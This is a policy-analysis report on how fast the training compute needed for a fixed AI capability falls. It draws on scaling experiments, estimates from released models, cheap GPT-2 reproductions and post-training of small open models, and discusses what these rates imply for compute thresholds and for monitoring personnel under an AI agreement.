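The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, which combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Since loss can't be compared across datasets, the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. Including data answers the objection that the laboratory work ignored it, but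 this experiment still doesn't show a threefold yearly gain at small scale.

Some improvements in data may favor small actors. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw web text with five filtered versions. In a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five outperformed the raw text however long training continued. In models of 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones can learn something useful even from documents whose words are in random order. In practice, filtering could keep its advantage for a long time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all the text in their largest web collection, 240 trillion units, would start to beat a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, far more than any training run has used so far.

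### Slower growth, with occasional jumps

If the compute requirement falls by 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, the number of organizations able to reach the capability grows much more slowly. With the same 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware and the exponent *a* = 0.5 from the economic model, ten organizations would become about 60 in five years instead of 300, or about 140 at Gundlach's 2.2-fold rate. The capable workforce would also grow more slowly, because fewer skilled people would gain access to enough compute.

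Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets benefit more from new algorithms than small ones do. For an agreement with a fixed capability threshold, how large a newcomer is matters less than how much compute the capability requires. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP and a new method cuts the compute required at that level by a factor of 50. Any organization with 2 × 10^23 FLOP can now reach the threshold, including many that could not have carried out the original run. For a capability that takes only 10^18 FLOP, the same method might cut the requirement by a factor of 2 and enable hardly any additional organizations to reach the threshold.

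Scale-dependent improvements thus spread demanding capabilities in jumps. Once developers have adopted a method, its gain at a fixed threshold stops growing. The gain keeps growing only for developers who train ever larger models, so a rate measured from those models overstates how fast the requirement falls for everyone else. A register of covered personnel might need few additions for several years and then many at once, after an invention whose timing nobody could have predicted.

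These rates also describe a developer who pre-trains a model from scratch, mostly on public text. They leave out post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to models that reason step by step was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models need more compute for inference. Newcomers may also learn from existing models through distillation. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* reports the smallest training runs that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold between January 2023 and early 2025. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of that probably reflects distillation and models specialized for the test, neither of which the laboratory experiments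 measure. An inspector would still have to count everyone who could use those methods.

The experiments also bear on whether an agreement needs to monitor researchers at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and they justify restricting research partly on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that this rate is too high if most past gains depended on larger runs. In that case, a compute limit alone would hold back capabilities for longer, and the case for banning and monitoring research would be weaker. If training runs kept growing, however, controls on research would work less well, because a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as its advantage grows.

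That argument is stronger for a limit near 10^18 FLOP, where the experimental evidence lies, than for one at 10^24. Developers working under the higher limit could still use every method that improves efficiency in runs of that size, and nobody has tested how many such methods remain to be found. Forethought also acknowledges that new methods might appear faster than the record suggests, since each increase in scale may make a different set possible. A cap on compute would make the requirement more likely to fall slowly, but negotiators who stopped monitoring researchers because of the cap would be assuming that the experimental results hold for runs roughly a million times larger.

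## Estimates from released models of how fast the compute requirement falls

Some released models were trained with far more compute than any controlled experiment has used, and their scores reflect everything their developers did, including post-training and better data. Most estimates based on these models show faster progress than the experiments do, but they range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from whether an estimate includes post-training and models that learned from stronger ones. An agreement with a fixed capability threshold has to account for both, so it needs the broader estimates, which are also the noisiest.

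### Fitting a formula to many models

The common figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models, with evaluations from 2012 to 2023. For about 231 of them they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the loss on standard collections of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. They fitted a formula of this kind:

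loss = *A*/(*N* × e^(*nt*))^*α* + *B*/(*D* × e^(*dt*))^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and *t* is the number of years since a reference date. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates *n* and *d* represent algorithmic progress, which reduces the parameters and text needed to reach a given loss each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(*n*+*d*) a year.

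The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

This method produces one rate for all levels of performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Ho, 2024) notes that this averaging needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Data from before 2017 are sparse. Models also grew while methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fitted rate implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but the researchers found no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. With later data,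 the confidence interval widened to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

The figure also leaves out post-training and stops in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied a related method to newer models, using a common scale for many benchmarks instead of loss. Epoch AI lists the paper's main result as a sixfold fall in required compute per year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across model families.

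### Following the least compute that reached each score

A simpler method is to fix a score, list the models that reached it, keep each one that used less training compute than any before it, and draw a line through those. The slope measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a capability falls after the first model reaches it. This includes progress from every method available to later developers, including distillation.

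Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculated at the time as the average of ten benchmarks.

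| Index score | Yearly fall in least compute | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 35 | 26-fold | 5 | January to September 2025 |
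| 40 | 16-fold | 6 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 55 | 11-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median of these rates is 16-fold a year. Scher also took their geometric mean, weighting each level by a subjective judgment of its worth, and got 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60.

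That average depends heavily on the line at 45, which starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. The line stays very steep without Grok 3, but leaving out the whole level lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold. Scher gave no weight to the lines above 45, which each join only two models released weeks apart.

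The line at 20 is probably the most reliable. It joins eight models over 28 months and begins with GPT-4, which scored 21.5. The lines at 5, 10 and 15 also begin with GPT-4, but models that used less compute may have reached those scores earlier, which would make these lines too steep.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, 11 times less. But the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, so its inference compute offset part of the reduction in training compute.

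Scher's overall estimate for those two years and the next was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Scher had previously assumed threefold. The difference matters for the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. Suppose someone has reached a capability with 10^26 FLOP. Others could reach it within the limit after about four years at threefold a year, or after a year and a half at 20-fold.

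### Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year

In a February 2026 essay published by Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho based it on judgment rather than calculation and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers publish too little about the compute they use in post-training for anyone to measure that trend reliably.

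One comparison in the essay avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The essay uses the rise in MMLU scores with pre-training compute among older GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to reach the higher score. This implies that the compute requirement fell 2- to 5-fold a year. The comparison uses only one pair of models and one test, but it covers about five years, much longer than any of Scher's lines.

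Better algorithms alone would struggle to explain a tenfold fall in the compute requirement each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Ho thinks that much of the difference comes from scale-dependent improvements and better data, including text generated by other models, but isn't sure that these are enough to explain the gap.

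### Differences between laboratories

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result. If laboratories with poor methods compensate by training on more data, their poor methods make data appear less useful than it is. The formula then attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overstates algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula understates progress instead.

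Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress. They estimated the exponent *β* at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed. The estimated rate of progress in using data is inversely proportional to *β*, so a first guess is that they overstated that rate about ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole threefold yearly gain, the gain would be only about 13 percent a year.

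Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill's simulations show that the error can be large in either direction. With true progress set at 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when better methods tended to occur with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 percent when they tended to occur with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5).

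Ho concedes that this could be a devastating objection to the 2024 result, but replies that several approaches all suggest progress of several times a year. To allow for differences between developers, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson gave each major developer its own level of efficiency in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Progress shared by all developers still cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score 7.5-fold between the first and last of three periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

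This supports the threefold figure less firmly than it seems to. In their regression, the whole gain comes by the middle period. For the ten major developers alone, the regression implies only a 2.2-fold gain over the whole period, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency, so Whitfill's problem could recur within a company. The study also leaves out reasoning models.

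In the same data, the annual rate of decline depends heavily on which developers one counts. The 50-fold fall for major developers is equivalent to six- or sevenfold a year, and the nearly 8,000-fold fall with small developers included to 60-fold or more a year.

Other evidence suggests much slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models and intermediate versions to estimate the upper range of scores that developers reach with a given pre-training budget. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, so high scores for a given budget apparently stayed about the same. The limit rose consistently only in mathematics. However, these limits describe what good developers typically achieve, whereas a catch-up line follows the single model that needed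 the least compute at each date. A few exceptional small models could steepen the line without moving the limit much.

### Double counting

Three well-known estimates are around three- or fourfold a year, but Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they measure different things. One is from the 2024 study. Another is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold for open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks this fall mostly reflects distillation into ever smaller models. The estimate also covers the cost of using a model, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

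The remaining estimate, about fourfold, is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Byrnes suspects that it includes some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their top speed. When it buys more chips, problems in connecting them reduce this to 40 percent, and its engineers then bring it back to 60. Their work looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But if the company also counts all its new chips at 60 percent when it measures the growth of its compute, it counts that gain twice. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, amount to less than tenfold in total, or about 30 percent a year.

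This objection applies to estimates in dollars or running time, but not to those by Ho and colleagues or Scher, who count the operations in a training run. That number stays the same when engineers use the chips more efficiently. Byrnes instead criticizes the 2024 study for treating the growing benefit of one scale-dependent improvement, the Transformer, as a series of new improvements. Neither argument rules out large savings from data and distillation, which Byrnes considers important but hard to quantify.

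### Training for the test and missing compute figures

Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally better at real work. If this is more common with newer models, old and new models with equal scores aren't equally capable, and the compute requirement appears to fall faster than it really does. Epoch AI considers this a reason to be slightly more skeptical, but not much more, because models do generalize to some extent. The effect probably varies by subject. On a mathematics benchmark, Mertens and colleagues measured an 11-fold shared gain instead of 7.5-fold, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. The Intelligence Index may also favor newer models, because it gives weight to tasks that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, such as using software tools.

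For an agreement, the size of this error depends on how negotiators define the threshold. A developer who trains for a public benchmark crosses a threshold defined by that benchmark, but may still be far from one defined by a dangerous skill.

Missing figures for closed models are harder to correct for, because they can bias a catch-up line either way. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including it might have made the line start lower and fall less steeply. Including a closed model that reached the level later with very little compute would make the line steeper. Errors in the compute estimates also matter more than usual, because the method selects the lowest figure at each date. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, mainly because of a few incorrect entries in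 the database.

Despite better data, estimates of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude as of October 2026, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

### A forecast for September 2026

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. A commenter on MIRI's analysis expected some model to reach 65 by 29 September 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, and gave an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Scher's own prediction was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

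A score of 65 no longer means the same thing, because Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the tests. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on the new version. By April 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's data. Artificial Analysis (2026) made the tests harder again in June, and further changes followed in September. Raschka (2026) warns that differences between versions may reflect new tests as well as better models. A fair check would therefore look for a cheaper model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same tests.

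Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B easily passes the performance part of that check. The programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that it scored 52, equal or close to the scores of much larger models. Its training compute is less certain. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × units of text. By that estimate, the 27-billion-parameter model meets the central forecast only if Alibaba trained it on less than about 1.9 trillion units, or less than about 6.2 trillion to meet the top of the forecast's interval. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Training the 27B model on the same amount would take about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, not much less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed.

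The forecast remains unresolved. Qwen 3.8 27B shows that a small model can far exceed the old level, but it probably doesn't show that the compute requirement fell 13-fold. A less capable model might have matched the old level with much less compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would be a better measure, because it puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144. Confirming the forecast would require a model that scored at least 144 by the deadline and had a reliable compute figure near 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

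### Adding cheaper hardware

Hardware has improved more slowly and steadily than algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Epoch AI's estimate, which Byrnes also uses, is 1.3-fold a year. The lower estimate is probably the better guide while demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

Multiplying 1.3 by the bottom, center and top of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress gives three rates at which cost falls. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to a $100 million training run that ten organizations can afford, using the exponent *a* = 0.5 from the economic model.

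| Rate | Algorithmic progress per year | Fall in cost per year | Cost after two years | Organizations able to pay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2-fold | 2.6-fold | $15 million | 26 |
| Middle | 10-fold | 13-fold | $600,000 | 130 |
| High | 50-fold | 65-fold | $24,000 | 650 |

The low rate is near Gundlach's estimate of 2.2-fold for small models with better data, and the middle rate is near Scher's most reliable line. The 3.9-fold fall used in the economic model lies between those two rates. These costs cover only the final training run, not salaries, failed attempts or, where a newcomer learns from a stronger model, the training of that model.

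The high rate becomes implausible when projected over several years. After five years at 50-fold, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^16, which a single A100 can perform in under two minutes. At the middle rate, it would take 10^20, or less than four days on the same chip. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. The faster rates probably describe the first year or two after a capability appears, when there is still a lot of waste to remove, so a slower rate is safer for longer plans.

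A compute threshold counts operations rather than dollars, so it only has to keep up with algorithmic progress. To cover the same capability after two years, authorities would have to lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^23 at the low rate, 10^22 at the middle rate, and 4 × 10^20 at the high rate. One A100 could perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP in about two weeks. Barnett, who uses a range of 3- to 60-fold, warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

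The assumed rate also determines how soon skilled people, rather than money, limit the number of projects. In the earlier invented example, ten organizations could pay at the start, and there were enough skilled people for 100 teams. Money would remain the limit for nearly eight years at the low rate but only about two at the middle rate, leaving an inspectorate far less time to find and register the people whom cheaper training brings within reach of the capability.

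## Older models rebuilt at lower cost

A reproduction shows what someone paid, on a known date, to match a capability that an earlier developer had reached. It needs no fitted curve, so it is a useful check on estimates that range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. In the best documented case, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. That is close to 2.6-fold, the lowest of the three rates of cost decline derived from Epoch AI's range.

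### GPT-2 for $73

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, the price of renting 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training took three hours on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $24 an hour, the run cost $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2's.

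By 9 March 2026 the record had fallen further, to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. At the same hourly price, that is about $43, or a thousandth of the original cost.

The cost did not fall steadily. Karpathy had already matched GPT-2 on a different test in 2024, for $672 by Gundlach's account. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that the first version of the project needed about 12 hours, or $288, to slightly outperform GPT-2. The cost then fell almost sevenfold in five months, on the same kind of server at the same rental price. The most likely explanation is that few people had a reason to train a 2019 model as cheaply as possible until Karpathy turned it into a public contest. A published price is therefore only an upper limit on what a determined group would have needed at the time, and the requirement may have fallen years before anyone demonstrated it.

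### One person to run it, dozens to find it

Nanochat's list of records, published in early March, credits two people, Karpathy and a contributor called ddudek, who found a better dataset. AI agents found the improvements behind the 9 March record by experimenting on a smaller model without human direction.

However, the count of two is misleading because Karpathy took most of the optimizations from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a smaller model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records in the contest between May 2024 and March 2026, set by 36 contributors who together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to existing ideas they adapted, and only 1.6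 to ideas they invented. Most of the speedup thus came from work by people outside the contest, whom nobody has counted. The credits for recent work are also incomplete. One of the inventors of an optimizer called NorMuon commented under Karpathy's write-up to ask for a reference, because the text had described the method under another name.

One person can run the finished recipe. A single script covers everything from preparing the text to chatting with the model. The user chooses only the number of layers, and the code works out the other settings. Anyone who can rent a server and follow instructions can therefore reach GPT-2's level without understanding why the method works, and a register of everyone able to do so would be pointless. This does no harm here because the model is so weak that Karpathy compares talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. Publishing an equally complete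 recipe for a dangerous capability would enlarge the workforce able to reach it just as abruptly.

The contest's third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted. An agreement that defines covered personnel as only the staff of declared companies could miss the people who develop the next such method.

### Where the saving came from

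In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software optimization for the particular chips and setup | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's trend of 30 percent a year, compounded over seven years. The other three are rough guesses that bring the product to 600, and Byrnes admits he has not checked them in detail. Data gets the largest share because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat's January model was trained on a carefully filtered collection of educational text. A later record supports the emphasis on data, since it cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours mainly by switching to another dataset.

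Counting operations gives a partial check. Karpathy's $73 nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-2's total is uncertain because OpenAI never said how many times the model went through its training text, but Gundlach assumes ten passes, which implies about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. On that assumption, nanochat needed 22 times fewer operations, and each operation cost 27 times less. Byrnes's factors instead imply 40 times fewer operations, from better algorithms and data, and a cost per operation 15 times lower, from better hardware and optimization. Twenty passes is also plausible and would give factors of 44 and 13, close to Byrnes's.

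Gundlach thinks the true figure for GPT-2 could be three times higher or lower than the estimate based on ten passes. Across that range, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 a year. This rate measures algorithmic progress in the same terms as a compute threshold, and it agrees much better with the laboratory experiments on small models than with the tenfold or faster rates from released models. But nanochat's contest covers only pre-training, so the comparison provides little evidence about post-training.

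The fall in cost per operation is harder to divide between hardware and software. For the $672 reproduction in 2024, Gundlach credits hardware with a factor of about 10, more than Byrnes allows for a period two years longer. Gundlach compared the rental prices and top speeds of the two chips involved, while Byrnes used a general trend. Byrnes also notes that newer chips suit Transformers better, which their top speeds may not reflect. Gundlach attributes a further factor of 3 to using fewer operations, leaving a factor of 2.25 for software that keeps the chips busier. Since the inputs could be off by a factor of four, the gain from this software could be close to nothing or quite large.

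METR cites Whitfill's estimate as a 707-fold speedup since 2019 on unchanged hardware, while Byrnes's figures imply a 100-fold speedup. Yet Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. They disagree mostly about how much faster software made each operation, which affects a newcomer's budget but not where a compute threshold should be.

### Above GPT-2, and outside language models

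Reproductions with a known cost, date and number of people are harder to find at higher capability levels. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes one of the clearest. Working alone in the evenings, Vergnes wrote the training code, debugged it on a consumer graphics card, and then rented eight Nvidia B200 chips for 43 hours. The resulting 3.8-billion-parameter model's CORE score of 0.384 is far above GPT-2's 0.2565 and also above the 0.310 of a nanochat model that had cost about the same. By the usual formula, the run took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one and a half times Gundlach's figure for GPT-2. Compute on the scale of GPT-2's original run can now produce a much better model, which is an example of the performance effect. It is unclear from this one score how close the model comes to GPT-3.

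Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 at lower cost but gave no head count. Evidence for GPT-4 is weaker still. OpenAI staff have said that a handful of people could retrain it, but those people would start with the company's code and experience. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less compute. However, post-training and distillation make those cases harder to interpret.

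RoseTTAFold, the academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2, is a test of how far a team can get without a published recipe. Its builders knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure directly from groups of related sequences, and they knew in outline which kinds of network it used. They did not know the exact design, loss functions or training methods, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold appeared.

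RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute but scored lower, so the comparison isn't evidence that the compute requirement fell, and Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient system. The case is better evidence of how secrecy affects replication. Withholding the details kept a capable outside team from fully matching AlphaFold 2's result, but the team had achieved most of it about seven months later.

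| Capability | First date and cost | Later date and cost | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's score on CORE | 2019, $43,000 | January 2026, $73; March 2026, about $43 | Two, with AI agents for the last record; 36 in the speedrun they drew on |
| GPT-3's performance | 2020, at least $4.6 million | 2022, about a tenth as much (Mosaic's claim) | No figure |
| CORE score of 0.384 | No figure | September 2026, $998 | One |
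| 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet | 2017, over $1,000 | 2021, $5 | No figure |
| Protein-structure prediction near AlphaFold 2's level | Late 2020, 3 × 10^21 FLOP | July 2021, 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, with lower accuracy | A small academic team |

In the three cases with two prices, the yearly fall in cost was about 2.5-fold for GPT-2 over seven years, 3.2-fold for GPT-3 over two years, and 3.8-fold for ImageNet over four years. These rates are at best weak support for the idea that most of the waste disappears soon after a capability first appears. The rate was slowest over the longest period, as expected, but it was slower over two years than over four, and the cases differ in many other ways.

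### What the price of a final run leaves out

Both GPT-2 prices cover only chip rental for one successful run. They exclude salaries, data preparation, and failed experiments. Karpathy tried several other datasets that made the results worse before he tried the one that set the record in early March.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives an idea of how much experimentation the cost of a final run can leave out. The company let two AI coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 time. They lowered the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, or 2 percent, a result anyone can now reproduce for the price of a single run. At the $3 an hour that nanochat assumes for the older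 H100, the search would have cost $42,000, nearly as much as OpenAI's original run.

Whether an inspector should count such search costs therefore depends on what others have published. A newcomer who has the full method avoids nearly all of them, while one who has to rediscover a secret method may spend many times the cost of the final run and needs people who can judge which experiments are promising.

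GPT-2 is also an unusually easy target. The rebuilt model fits on one server, a full attempt takes an afternoon, and smaller test runs take about five minutes. Karpathy repeated the same run seven times to see how much the results varied, which a developer attempting a run of 10^25 FLOP could not do. Small tests also help less at that scale. Karpathy found that one optimizer setting needed a different value in a larger model, and he advises checking such choices at full size. But the improvements that the AI agents found on a 12-layer model worked just as well on one with 24 layers. People also tend to attempt reproductions they expect to finish, so the published cases probably make rebuilding a typical capability look cheaper than it is.

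Even for GPT-2, whether a run succeeds is partly luck. In those seven identical runs, the CORE score ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs scored below GPT-2. Karpathy accepted the record because the average was just high enough. If an agreement defined its capability threshold by a test score, it would have to specify how many runs count. Otherwise, a developer could train the same model several times and declare only a run that scored below the threshold.

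Two models can also have the same score without being equivalent. Training on educational text prepares a model well for tests of knowledge and reasoning, so nanochat may match GPT-2 on CORE but be worse at other kinds of writing. Such differences can matter more for practical abilities. A biologist who needs an accurate protein structure may find a system at 80 percent much less useful than one at 90, or just as useful if the protein is easy. Scores are similarly hard to interpret for dangerous abilities, which may also depend on post-training, software tools or laboratory equipment that CORE doesn't measure.

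## Post-training, distillation and inference compute as routes for small teams

The people who rebuilt GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2 trained their models from scratch. Few newcomers need to do that now, because companies publish the weights of models that cost millions of dollars to train and sell access to better ones. A small team can post-train a published model, distill a stronger one, or spend more inference compute on each question. Teams using post-training and distillation have reached mathematics scores that leading models set less than a year earlier, for between about $20 and $8,000 in chip rental. Those figures exclude the cost of training the underlying model. The number of people who can take these routes therefore depends more on which models others have made available than on the price of compute.

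### Post-training an open model

In *s1*, published in early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason step by step. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini produce a reasoning trace (the written-out steps) for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two existing models could answer, then chose 1,000 questions spread over 50 fields. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At the price nanochat assumes, $3 per H100-hour, that is about $21.

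The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. It reached 56.7 percent when the researchers' software made the model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months earlier, scored 44.6 percent. The contest has only 30 problems, so the three scores for the Qwen model represent 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, the model's score rose less, from 49.0 to 59.6 percent, well below o1-preview's 73.3.

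Choosing the examples took most of the skill. Simpler ways of picking 1,000 questions, such as random selection, lowered AIME scores by around 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Only 53.6 percent of the chosen traces ended in a correct answer, which suggests that the model learned a way of working more than it learned mathematics. If so, most of the ability was already in the base model. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) supports this with results for Qwen models of several sizes trained on the same 1,000 examples. The AIME score was 6.7 percent with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, 23.3 percent with 14 billion and 36.7 percent with 32 billion. The last score is four problems below what Muennighoff and colleagues measured before adding "Wait", which shows how much scores on so short a test can vary.

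Later teams got much more out of small models by adding reinforcement learning. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, started from an Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 6.7 percent on AIME 2024. They first fine-tuned it, mostly on public data, to produce many different solutions to a problem. They then rewarded correct answers, giving most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. The resulting model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 80.3 percent, slightly above the 79.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters. Training took 3,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $7,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

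The same group at the Chinese company Weibo followed this with a 3-billion-parameter model in June 2026. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.3 percent on that year's AIME, about the same as models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The model also passed 123 of 128 attempts at problems from programming contests held that April and May, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the result. But it scored 70.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, far below the 91.9 percent scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

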